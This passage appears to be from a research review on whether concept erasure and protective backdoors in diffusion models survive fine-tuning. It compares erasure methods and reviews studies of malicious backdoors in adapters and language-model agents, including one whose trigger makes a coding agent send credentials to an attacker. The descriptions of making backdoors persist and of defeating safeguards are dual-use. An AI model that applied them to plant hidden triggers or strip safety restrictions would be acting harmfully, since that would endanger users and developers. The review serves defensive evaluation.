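ESD, UCE and MACE were not designed to survive further training. Other researchers have since built safeguards that are, and most report that less of the forbidden content comes back. But a safeguard may hold when a user trains the model on pictures of a dog and fail when someone trains it on the forbidden content, and papers don't always distinguish these cases. For example, *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "relearning attack" whose training pictures contain nothing of the erased concept, so it tests the first case, resurgence.

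### How quickly erased objects return

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly retrained the models to see whether the objects would return. One form of retraining used example pictures of the object, and the other took its training target from a model's own noise predictions. The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

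| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | Retrained on pictures | Retrained on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75% | 0.5% | 47% | 77% |
| UCE | 75% | 11% | 58% | 49% |

Models erased with UCE often changed least when researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated material, but here about half of their images showed the erased object again. Resistance to unrelated training is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to relearning.

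Results for individual objects varied widely around the averages. After UCE, training on a few example pictures raised chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, above the original model's 77%. Golf balls, which UCE had barely erased, fell from 69% to 15%. Such training can evidently displace some of what a model had already learned.

Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the ability dormant. The results from retraining on example pictures can't establish this on their own, because the same kind of training can teach a model a subject it has never seen. A fairer comparison would include a model that had never learned the object, like the control in *From Dormant to Deleted*. The retraining on predictions is better evidence if the predictions came from the erased model and not the original, but the paper's notation leaves this unclear. For a developer who wants to keep content out, whether the ability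 was dormant or relearned matters less than how easily retraining restores it. In a timed test with one object, both forms of retraining took under seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

The paper's evidence on artistic styles is weaker. After retraining on pictures, one style had a CLIP score of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the original model. A gap this large suggests that the researchers measured the two differently.

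### Rehearsing the attack during erasure

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) prepare a model for retraining by adding simulated retraining to existing erasure methods. The program makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy briefly on forbidden pictures and measures how well it has relearned them. It then adjusts the original model so that the next copy will relearn them less well.

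Let F be the model's loss on forbidden pictures and R its loss on permitted ones. If the rehearsal consists of one small training step of size τ, the program minimises approximately

−F + τ‖∇F‖² + τζ(∇F · ∇R)

where ∇F and ∇R are the gradients of the two losses and ζ is a weight. The term −F keeps the model bad at drawing the forbidden content. The squared length of ∇F should be small because a small gradient makes each step of relearning less effective. The last term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that a step towards the forbidden content makes the model worse at permitted content. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. Someone who retrains the model to draw nudity should find that it has trouble drawing women at all.

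They applied the rehearsal to six versions of existing methods that had erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained the models for 300 steps on either harmless or harmful pictures. These pictures came from Flux, while the erasure had used pictures from Stable Diffusion, so the test did not simply repeat the rehearsal. The table shows the share of test images in which a detector found nudity.

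| Erasure method | Harmless training, ordinary | Harmless training, with rehearsal | Harmful training, ordinary | Harmful training, with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, weak setting | 15% | 4% | 54% | 38% |
| ESD-u, strong setting | 6% | 3% | 36% | 26% |
| ESD, whole network | 15% | 6% | 60% | 36% |
| SDD | 18% | 8% | 54% | 35% |
| UCE | 27% | 4% | 58% | 43% |
| RECE | 8% | 6% | 23% | 15% |

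All these rates are consistent with 142 images per test, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

The rehearsal helped in every row, but it worked much better against harmless training. With UCE, for example, harmless training raised nudity from 17% to 27% without the rehearsal and from 1% to 4% with it. Harmful training still restored much of the nudity. With the weak ESD setting, the rehearsed model reached 30% after 200 steps, more than the 25% the ordinary model reached after 100. The rehearsal delayed the return of nudity, but an attacker could train for longer.

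The choice of erasure method mattered at least as much. RECE starts with UCE's edit, then repeatedly finds and erases encodings that still produce the concept. Even without a rehearsal, it reached only 23% after harmful training, less than any of the other five versions with a rehearsal. On this evidence, a more thorough erasure works better than a rehearsal, though developers can combine the two.

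Self-destruction also seems to be partly temporary. In a test of 12 training steps, a prompt for "woman" produced no human features after the first step. The figures then improved, although their quality remained fairly low. After 300 steps, the detector found nudity in at least a third of the images from most of the rehearsed models, so those models could draw bodies well enough for it to recognise.

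ResAlign, which Boheng Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, also anticipates later fine-tuning. It avoids following every training step by treating the fine-tuned model as the solution to a simpler problem. Roughly, it looks for weights θ′ that minimise

L(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2γ)

where L is the fine-tuning loss, θ is the erased model's weights and γ controls how far the weights can move. ResAlign then adjusts θ so that the solution produces less harmful content. It also varies the simulated fine-tuning settings, so that the protection does not depend on a single setup.

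*Erased but Recoverable* tests ResAlign against the paper's own method, SHACE. After DreamBooth training on four pictures of a dog, the nudity rate rose from 12% to 14% with ResAlign and from 2% to 6% with SHACE. With prompts designed to get around the erasure, the rate stayed at 38% with ResAlign and rose from 14% to 26% with SHACE. ResAlign's protection therefore persisted better in this test, but SHACE still let less nudity through, which will usually matter more to developers.

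ResAlign did less well with guns. Its rate for the prompts designed to defeat erasure rose from 36% to 56% after the dog training. After fine-tuning with two methods that SHACE's designers had not used to develop it, ResAlign's rate for ordinary prompts rose from 4% to 12% with one and 14% with the other, while SHACE's rose from 0% to 4%. The comparison does not cover relearning for either safeguard.

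### Giving an attacker a bad starting point

The idea of rehearsing an attack on an image model goes back at least to Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*. They wanted to publish a model whose weights are a bad place from which to start learning a forbidden concept. Let θ stand for the weights that the publisher can change and φ for the numbers that an attacker trains, such as an adapter or a word embedding. IMMA tries to solve

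max over θ of L(θ, φ\*), where φ\* minimises L(θ, φ) over φ

Here L is the attacker's loss on pictures of the forbidden concept. The inner problem finds the attacker's best result, and the outer problem makes that result as bad as possible. Solving the inner problem fully in every round would take too long, so the program takes one training step per round, starting from where the last one ended. The program changes only the cross-attention weights of the published model.

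Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA against LoRA, DreamBooth and textual inversion, which is particularly relevant to sites where people share embeddings. They also applied IMMA to models from which ESD had already erased a style or object, and reported that it made the erased content harder to relearn.

The main measure of IMMA's effect is the relative drop in similarity to the forbidden concept. If retraining produces pictures with a similarity of a without IMMA and b with it, the score is (a − b)/a. A drop from 0.8 to 0.4 would score 50%. This shows that the model relearned the concept less well, but a similarity of 0.4 might still be enough for a recognisable picture.

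IMMA can also make the model worse at learning permitted concepts, according to Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*. They propose alternating between two kinds of training. One trains the whole denoising network on permitted pictures to preserve normal use. The other changes the cross-attention layers to minimise

−L_forbidden + β · L_noise

The first term makes the model's predictions for forbidden pictures worse. The second pushes the network's internal signals for those pictures towards random noise. Abdalla and colleagues include the second term because a model can produce poor output while its earlier layers still hold information about the concept, and later training could reuse that information.

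Unlike IMMA, GIFT does not simulate a particular attack method. One experiment compared GIFT, IMMA and ESD by training each protected model to imitate Van Gogh and then asking it for a painting of a cat in his style. The ESD model regained the style within 100 training steps. The IMMA model kept producing noise, while GIFT blocked the style until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model's pictures resembled the training pictures but did not show the requested cat.

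This result is useful because someone who trains a model on Van Gogh's paintings already has them, and a model that can only reproduce them is little help in making new imitations. However, the test used only 20 pictures, and the protection would be less valuable if longer training or more pictures taught the model to generalise.

Models protected with GIFT learned permitted subjects better than models protected with IMMA. In tests covering 26 objects, GIFT's scores for permitted subjects were close to those of an unprotected model, while IMMA's were generally much lower. But GIFT's scores for forbidden objects usually fell between those of IMMA and the unprotected model, so its protection was somewhat weaker than IMMA's.

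For explicit content, the main evidence is sample images, which were noisy or failed after harmful training. An extra 1,000 steps of training on a harmless prompt seemed to strengthen this resistance and improve normal use. Abdalla and colleagues do not explain why. The opposite happened to many erased models, and a developer would need a larger test before relying on this result.

GIFT protects against one concept at a time and needs a representative set of forbidden pictures. Abdalla and colleagues also expect more damage when forbidden and permitted content look alike, and they do not claim full immunity. Blocking thousands of people's likenesses on a platform would be much harder than what they tested.

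### Teaching a replacement

Yuan and colleagues attribute the return of erased concepts to the way most erasure methods train the model. They argue that an erasure loss pushes the model away from the good solution found in its original training, while a second loss keeps it close enough to preserve normal images. The model ends up somewhere in between. Further training on permitted pictures then pulls it back towards the original solution, which restores the erased concept.

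Their alternative, DiMUM, pairs forbidden prompts with permitted pictures and uses the ordinary training loss, rather than training the model to perform badly at anything. A request for Van Gogh's style might then produce an abstract painting. This is meant to bring the model to a new solution that further training on permitted pictures won't move it away from.

To test this, they used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on paintings in 50 styles. After erasing Van Gogh's style, they trained the model on images the original model had generated in other styles. The table gives the share of test images that showed Van Gogh's style after this training. SalUn changes only the weights most closely involved in the concept being erased.

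| Method | Erasure for 1,000 steps | Erasure for 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% |

DiMUM did much better than SalUn at both lengths, but longer erasure also helped SalUn, whose rate fell to 9% with 5,000 steps. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore depend on how long the developer trains with each one, and comparing them at a single length could exaggerate the gap.

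The ESD result is more extreme than those from most other tests of resurgence, probably in part because the fine-tuning pictures came from the original model. Training on them could have pulled the erased model back towards the original. The set was also large, because it matched the number of permitted paintings. The experiment is therefore a demanding test of unrelated fine-tuning, but an ordinary user would be unlikely to fine-tune a model this way.

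Tests on small models show that resistance to retraining can vary greatly with the concept erased. Yuan and colleagues erased one class at a time from a model that draws ten kinds of object, using DiMUM for 20,000 steps. They then trained it for 60,000 steps on new pictures of the other nine classes. During this training, automobiles appeared in at most 0.7% of the images requested, but cats appeared in up to 20%. When the model was trained on the original pictures of the other classes instead, the figures were 3% and 25%.

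DiMUM's explanation gives no reason to expect the same resistance to relearning from correctly captioned pictures of Van Gogh's paintings. These would directly contradict the replacement, so the ordinary training loss would favour Van Gogh again. The experiments do not include this case.

### Leaving some attention heads alone

*Erased but Recoverable* introduces SHACE, a method that tries to protect erasure from retraining by choosing which weights the erasure changes. Each attention layer combines the results of several *heads*, which perform separate attention calculations. The researchers fine-tuned ordinary copies of Stable Diffusion on five harmless subjects and looked for heads whose output changed little in direction or strength. They then froze the 30 most stable of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 128 cross-attention heads during erasure, so that the erasure had to change other weights.

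The paper argues against putting the erasure into stable heads, even though fine-tuning changes them least. After researchers fine-tuned erased models, the stable heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. The paper takes this as a sign that stable heads tend to return to their original behaviour and undo any erasure stored there. But the distance after fine-tuning doesn't show how far the heads had moved during erasure. Stable heads may be closer to the original partly because erasure had changed them less.

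The paper's ablation, a test that removes or changes parts of a method to see which ones matter, allows a better check. The researchers erased guns while freezing different sets of heads, then trained each model on the four dog pictures. The table shows how often guns appeared before and after that training. A program optimised the adversarial prompts to get around the erasure.

| Frozen heads | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
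|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 20 most stable | 4% → 4% | 14% → 18% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 50 most stable | 6% → 6% | 20% → 22% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

The paper does not give the number of prompts, but every score in the ablation is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 images per test. If so, guns appeared in 17 images with no frozen heads and in three with SHACE, and that difference is too large to be due to chance. Freezing randomly chosen heads did better than SHACE by one image.

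For ordinary prompts, freezing some heads helped a great deal, but which heads were frozen made no visible difference. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation well. Freezing the 30 least stable heads should have made the erasure fragile, because it leaves the stable ones free to absorb the erasure, but it did as well as SHACE.

The choice of heads appears to matter with adversarial prompts, where SHACE's final rate was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable ones. But most of that gap existed before the dog training. The rates then rose by six, eight and ten points respectively, so SHACE's increase was only two to four points smaller than the others, or one or two images out of 50. Choosing stable heads seems to have made the original erasure more resistant to adversarial prompts, but there is little evidence that it made the erasure last longer. With a second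 set of prompts designed to defeat erasure, SHACE and random heads both had a final rate of 8%.

Freezing heads also weakened protection against adversarial prompts before fine-tuning, when the model with no frozen heads did best, at 4%. A developer who compared the models only at release would choose that version, even though it did worst after the dog training.

When the researchers added frozen stable heads to ESD, the rate for guns rose from 2% to 10% after the dog training, compared with 2% to 24% without the frozen heads. With adversarial prompts, the final rate was 45% with the frozen heads and 51% without them. The frozen heads therefore help with ordinary prompts even without SHACE's own erasure loss, but they help much less against someone who searches for the right wording.

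SHACE also kept most images free of guns when the researchers trained for longer or on other subjects. Guns appeared in 8% of images after 600 steps on the dog, and in 4% after training on a person or a vase. These tests were still narrow, each using four pictures of one subject. SHACE has not been tested under conditions like those of the celebrity experiments, which used far more pictures and steps.

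None of the tests trained SHACE on the erased concept. According to the paper, SHACE, like other methods that change a model's weights, has no general guarantee against relearning, and the amount of recovery would probably depend on the data, the training method and the length of training.

### Slower relearning that did not carry over

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, tried to measure relearning directly. Their score adds up a model's excess error on the forgotten material over the course of retraining:

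Σₜ [E(θₜ) − E(θ\*)]

where θₜ is the model after t steps, E its error on that material, and θ\* a model that has fully learned it. A higher score means slower relearning. The score depends partly on where the model starts, since a model with a large initial error adds more to the total even if it then learns at the same rate.

Tran and Woo's theory suggests two ways to raise the score. One is to increase the model's error on the forbidden material during erasure. The other is to shrink the weights slightly and add random noise at each step, which should make the model behave more like an untrained one. In tests on image classifiers, models erased with these additions relearned the forbidden material slowly and still performed well on the remaining data.

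The advantage did not carry over to Stable Diffusion. The researchers could not train that model with plain gradient descent, which their theory assumes, so they used Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Method | Nudity score before relearning | Relearning delay |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.41 | 538 |
| ESD with noise | 0.22 | 524 |
| ESD with both additions | 0.33 | 517 |
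| SalUn | 0.50 | 530 |
| SalUn with noise | 0.27 | 525 |
| SalUn with both additions | 0.25 | 507 |

Every version with an addition relearned faster than the method it was meant to improve, including the versions with only the increased error. The differences are small, at 5% or less, and the paper's table doesn't show how much they vary between runs. The noise made the models less likely to produce nudity before retraining, but it didn't make them slower to relearn it.

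Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam. This is plausible because Adam rescales its steps, which can make up for the small or uneven gradients that slow plain gradient descent. Meta-unlearning also relies partly on small gradients, so it might have the same weakness. However, the two sets of experiments used different kinds of model as well as different optimisers. Retraining the classifiers with Adam would show how much of the reversal is due to the optimiser.

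### Durable safeguards in language models

Researchers have tried similar designs on open language models and tested whether the reported resistance holds up when others attack it. Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. This method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. They reported that safeguards against weapons-related knowledge and harmful requests withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

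Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) tested TAR again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, along with representation noising, the method from which GIFT takes its noise term. They found that small changes to the attacks could defeat both defences. In some cases, a different random seed was enough to change the result. The original tests had therefore measured resistance to particular training runs, and an attacker can use different ones.

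This is a serious warning for the image methods, most of which have much less evidence behind them. GIFT's success with Van Gogh and SHACE's with guns could depend on training details that nobody has yet varied. A convincing test would use many training settings and let people who did not design the defence look for settings that break it.

Recent experiments on language models also found that safeguards withstand harmless training better than relearning. SaLoRA, for example, preserved nearly all of a Llama model's refusals through harmless training but failed against most attacks when a small share of the training data was harmful.

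A developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training instead of suppressing it afterward. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

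This is good evidence that leaving knowledge out of a model can work for longer than suppressing knowledge it already has. Unrelated fine-tuning can't restore knowledge the model never had, so resurgence is largely no longer a problem. The model would have to learn the material for the first time, and how long the protection lasts depends on how much there is to learn.

That makes the result less encouraging for images. Technical knowledge about biological weapons involves many facts that a model can't easily infer from the rest of its training. An image model, by contrast, can learn a new face or object from a handful of pictures because it can already draw faces and objects in general. Gao and colleagues similarly think nudity is easier to relearn because the model retains the concept of skin. Removing every related concept would make the model much less useful.

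Complete filtering is also hard, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced some nudity despite filtering. For a person's likeness, filtering would at best force an attacker to collect a few photographs and train an adapter, which people who make deepfakes already do.

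## Experiments on malicious backdoors in shared components

Few researchers have studied protective backdoors, but many have studied malicious ones, in which the trigger is secret and the response is something the attacker wants, such as an explicit picture or a leaked password. Experiments on these attacks show how long a trained response can last when people fine-tune a component, merge it with others or try to remove the backdoor. In nearly all of these experiments, however, the person making the change does not know the trigger.

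### Triggers that outlast concept erasure

In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor in an image model still works after someone erases the concept it targets. For example, an attacker might publish a model in which a meaningless string of letters produces pictures of a particular actor. A platform might then erase the actor from the model, check that his name no longer produces pictures of him, and release the model as safe, even though the string might still produce them.

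They planted triggers for ten celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then applied six erasure methods. Three of these (RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn) also search for other ways to produce the concept and try to block them. The table gives the share of images in which a detector recognised the celebrity when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Erasure method | Trigger in the text encoder | Trigger in cross-attention | Trigger throughout the denoising network |
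|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74% | 92% |
| UCE | Under 10% | 69% | 82% |
| ESD | Under 10% | 16% | 55% |
| MACE | Under 10% | 0% | 49% |
| RECE | Under 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Receler | Under 10% | 0% | 19% |
| AdvUnlearn | 44% | 8% | 57% |

A backdoor in the text encoder gives the trigger string nearly the same encoding as the celebrity's name. If erasure stops the denoising network from responding to that encoding, the trigger stops working too. AdvUnlearn edits only the encoder, which probably explains why this kind of backdoor often survived it.

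Triggers embedded throughout the denoising network survived erasure best. After erasure with RECE, the celebrity was recognisable in 9% of images generated from their name and 80% of those generated from the trigger, so a platform that tested only the name would think the erasure had mostly worked. Receler removed more of these triggers than any other method, but it also made the model worse at drawing other celebrities, whom the detector recognised in 67% of images, compared with 92% for the original model.

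The same pattern appeared on Flux. With ESD, a detector found 275 exposed body parts across 931 prompts on a clean model and 761 on a model with a deeply planted trigger.

These results suggest that a trained response is harder to remove by accident when it involves more of the network. LoRAShield edits only cross-attention, so its restrictions may be less durable, although Braun and colleagues tested erasure, not ordinary fine-tuning.

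### Image adapters used together

*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) showed that an image adapter can work normally until the user adds a common adjective to the prompt. An adapter for drawing cars, for example, would then draw a cat. The trigger adjective worked in 99.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. In adapters for artistic styles, triggers produced nudity, violence and other disturbing content in about 75% to 88% of images.

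After ordinary training on the same kind of mixed data, the hidden response appeared only about 5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two prompts, since a small adapter has trouble learning very different responses to nearly identical phrases. A protective backdoor in an adapter might therefore fail even before anyone modified it, because it would also have to respond very differently to similar prompts, such as "a portrait of her" and "a nude portrait of her."

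The researchers also loaded several backdoored adapters at once. With four, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. CLIP scores for ordinary prompts also fell, from about 31 to 27 for objects and from about 31 to 23 for styles, so some of the lost attack success may reflect a general decline in how well the model followed prompts. The paper does not report what happens when someone fine-tunes a backdoored adapter.

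Loading a second, matching adapter triggers the attacks in *LoRango*, so the prompt needs no special wording. Matched pairs produced the intended change in 98.7% of images on SDXL and 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Either adapter alone did so in 2.8% to 4.6% of images. In a test of four pairs, mismatched adapters moved the picture towards the attacker's target in 0.5% of cases.

Adding four unrelated adapters to a matched pair left the success rate between 87% and 99%, depending on the hidden change. The style change was the most fragile, as its success rate fell from 98% to 87% and its average effect shrank by 31%. Other combinations made the hidden change stronger. With one extra adapter, the effect on scene structure grew by 35%.

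These experiments make it plausible that a protective response could survive when users combine adapters in ordinary ways, but it would still have to suppress any forbidden content the other adapters add.

### Merging by averaging and by design

An adapter loaded at full strength keeps all of its weight changes, but some methods of merging shrink them. If someone averages the changes from N models, the merged change is

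Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N)/N

With six models, each contributes only a sixth of its original change, so a backdoor has to work at that reduced size.

*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. It tested an existing attack in which one malicious model corrupts a merged model. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time when the attacker had retrained all of the malicious model's weights, but only 30% to 59% of the time when the attacker had used LoRA.

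Yin and colleagues suspect that the backdoors weakened after merging because LoRA had changed the weights too little. In one of their two settings, full retraining moved the weights a distance of 129 from the original model, while LoRA moved them only 4 to 8. Their own attack amplified the harmful part of the change and restored the success rate to over 98% on one data set. The earlier drop therefore resulted from how the attacker had trained the model, and does not show that LoRA backdoors necessarily weaken when merged.

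Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, found a similar contrast in language models. In their scenario, an attacker trains one backdoored adapter, merges it with useful adapters that others have shared, and publishes the combinations. On a Llama model with adapters for commonsense questions, plain merging left the backdoor working 55% of the time. The researchers' two recommended methods raised this to about 96%. With those methods, accuracy on the questions was about 85%, compared with 88% for the useful adapters alone.

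The backdoors' success also depended on the useful adapter. With plain merging, the same kinds of backdoor worked 85% of the time alongside medical adapters and 96% alongside coding adapters. On a Mistral model with commonsense adapters, backdoors worked 73% and 83% of the time with the two recommended methods, so the methods' success on Llama did not fully carry over.

The plain merging results are more relevant to a protective backdoor, because the creator of a restricted adapter has no control over how users merge it. In *LoRATK*, by contrast, the attacker does the merging and can choose a method that preserves the backdoor.

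*LoRATK* also found that the backdoor was mostly in one group of layers. In one test, deleting the adapter's changes to those layers reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero. A response can therefore survive many merges and still be easy to remove for someone who knows which layers contain it.

### Fine-tuning by an unsuspecting developer

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested backdoors in models that write and run code. When the model read material containing a particular comment, it tried to send a file of credentials to the attacker.

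A developer unaware of the backdoor then trained each model in two stages. The first was 3,000 updates of ordinary fine-tuning on successful examples of software work. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training rewards good results. The researchers also tested a strengthened backdoor designed to survive this training. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on 100 inputs containing the trigger. The original backdoor had worked every time before the developer's training.

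| Model size (parameters) | Original, after fine-tuning | Original, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the original backdoor, but the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed what was left. That second stage used only 150 updates and a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) one hundredth of the rate used in fine-tuning. It may not have changed the weights enough to remove the backdoor, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning in general preserves backdoors.

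More fine-tuning on the same examples also did little. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 more lowered it to 16%. When the researchers switched to new examples, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The new examples showed failed attempts, while the original ones showed successes, so novelty alone may not explain the drop. Still, a backdoor that seems to have stopped fading may fade again when the training material changes.

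The results also varied with the data used to plant the backdoor and train the model. In earlier experiments that divided the data differently, the backdoor kept 40% of its original success after fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest, respectively two and six times the figures in the table. A single persistence figure therefore doesn't reliably predict the result of another training run.

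Zhan and colleagues explain persistence with an approximation for one small training step. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the response. After a step of size η, the new loss is roughly

L − η(G_b · G_t)

where G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and G_t is the gradient of the developer's training loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the developer's training reinforces the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the training weakens it. Survival should therefore depend on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how well it fits with later training.

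The experiments broadly agreed with this. Among backdoors with a similar fit, the weakest worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with a better fit generally survived better. However, the researchers could not vary strength and fit completely independently. Also, an approximation for one step can't reliably predict the effect of thousands of steps.

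### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger has few good defences. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several on language adapters whose triggers made a model comply with harmful requests. Without any defence, the attacks worked 74% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the model. Brief fine-tuning on clean data barely changed the range, to 73% to 79%.

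This seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues' results, but the two studies used very different amounts of training. Huo and colleagues' fine-tuning took only 49 seconds on one model. LoRA updates may also be poorly suited to the task. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) argues that they are usually too weak to suppress a model's internal response to a trigger, and introduces a modified form of LoRA training that removes more of the backdoor. LoRA updates are not always too weak, since LoRA training on other celebrities undid most of ESD's celebrity erasure.

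LoRA-Patch compares the model's internal signals for harmful and harmless prompts, with and without the suspect adapter, to find how the adapter has shifted the signals associated with refusing a request. While the model runs, the patch pushes those signals back towards their original pattern. The defender needs a trusted copy of the base model, access to its internal signals and two small sets of prompts, but not the trigger or any of the attacker's training data.

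The patch reduced average attack success to between 39% and 50%, with little loss of accuracy on maths problems. It was less effective on adapters trained on commonsense questions, where attacks still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time. An attacker who anticipated the patch could also weaken it. Against such an attacker, the patch removed about 22% of the attack's success in testing, compared with 56% against an unprepared one.

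The method depends on refusals, so it does not apply directly to image components. It does show how hard it can be to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Even with a trusted base model for comparison, the defender left much of the backdoor in place and would have no direct way of knowing that it remained.

### Detecting a backdoor by guessing

Backdoors are easier to detect than to remove, but detection also depends on what the defender can guess. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026), Lelle tested adapters that train a small language model to recognise hostile prompts. The backdoor made the model label hostile prompts as harmless if they began with a reference to a particular internet standard. Accuracy on ordinary prompts remained about 95%.

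The behavioural detector adds many opening phrases to test prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers. It needs the base model, the adapter and the adapter's stated task, but not the exact trigger. When the test phrases shared words with the trigger, the detector separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. Without that overlap, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

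Partial overlap with the trigger phrase was enough to activate the backdoor because it responded to one word rather than the whole phrase. References to other standards in the same series activated it 96% of the time, and similar references to other organisations' standards only 17% of the time. On a Llama model, the backdoor responded instead to a common word at the start of the phrase. With a different trigger made of everyday words, no other type of phrase in the test set activated the backdoor, and one of the detector's two measures failed completely.

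Lelle also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. This test worked perfectly on the model used to develop it, but its AUC was only 0.65 on a larger model from the same family. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The behavioural test worked on the larger model without adjustment.

Similar ideas have shown promise for image models. *When LoRA Betrays* suggests checking whether an adapter has sharply changed the meaning of common phrases related to its subject, and the backdoored adapter in its example showed a clear change. Braun and colleagues used an existing monitor of the model's internal activity to distinguish prompts containing a trigger from those without one, and achieved an AUC of about 0.90.

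### When the user knows what is forbidden

Attackers choose triggers that other people are unlikely to find, which is why Braun and colleagues used a random string in their main experiments. The triggers of a protective backdoor are easy to guess because they have to be the words people would use to ask for the forbidden content. If a user asks for a "nude" picture of a real person and gets a red teapot, as could happen with a THEMIS embedding, they have found both the backdoor and one of its triggers.

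A person trying to defeat a protective backdoor can also measure progress by entering a forbidden prompt after every change, keeping the changes that help and discarding the rest. A developer who fine-tunes a model with a secret backdoor sees normal behaviour before and after, and so has no reason to keep modifying it. If each attempt to defeat a protective backdoor had an independent one-in-five chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about two thirds of the time, even though a study of single attempts would report that the backdoor survived in 80% of cases.

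The choice of training data makes the difference larger. An unsuspecting developer's examples are unrelated to the trigger, so the gradient from them may help the backdoor, harm it or hardly affect it. Training that pairs forbidden words with forbidden pictures works against a protective backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' approximation, the two gradients would tend to point in opposite directions, and each step would weaken the backdoor. A deliberate user still has to preserve the subject's likeness, which may limit how much training is worthwhile.

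Even when users mean no harm, a protective backdoor must work much more reliably after fine-tuning than a malicious one. A malicious backdoor that still works 20% of the time is dangerous. Zhan and colleagues warn that even two successes in 100 could cause harm if the attacker can keep trying. If a protective backdoor works only 20% of the time, up to 80% of forbidden prompts may produce what the user asked for.

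The results for malicious backdoors are most encouraging for protective use when image adapters are combined in ordinary ways, where hidden responses often still worked in about 90% of images or more. The fine-tuning results suggest that a trigger response can weaken severely even when nobody is trying to remove it. A protective backdoor would have to survive removal attempts by someone who knows the trigger and wants to preserve normal use, and none of these experiments tested that.

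## Theory of why restrictions fade or last

In experiments, some erased concepts return after brief training on other material, while others do not. Mathematical results are also mixed. Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a very simple image model and concluded that an erased concept must return to some degree whenever the new training overlaps with it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a developer can rebuild any neural network so that ordinary training never changes it. Both results rest on assumptions that real image components do not meet.

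### A linear model of fine-tuning after erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues keep the training method of a real image generator but replace the denoising network with a single matrix, W. An image is a list of numbers x₀, which the program mixes with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

When α_t is near 1, the result is almost all image, and when it is near 0, almost all noise. The model's guess at the noise is Wx_t, and training minimises the average of

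‖Wx_t − ε‖²

A concept is a set of directions, C, in which images can vary. Erasure sets the component of W in those directions to zero, so that P_C W = 0, where P_C is the projection onto C. Fine-tuning then continues with the same loss on new images.

Let Σ be the covariance of the new images, which records how much they vary in each direction, and suppose they average to zero. The noisy images have covariance Σ_t = α_tΣ + (1 − α_t)I, where I is the identity matrix. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient

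2(WΣ_t − √(1 − α_t) I)

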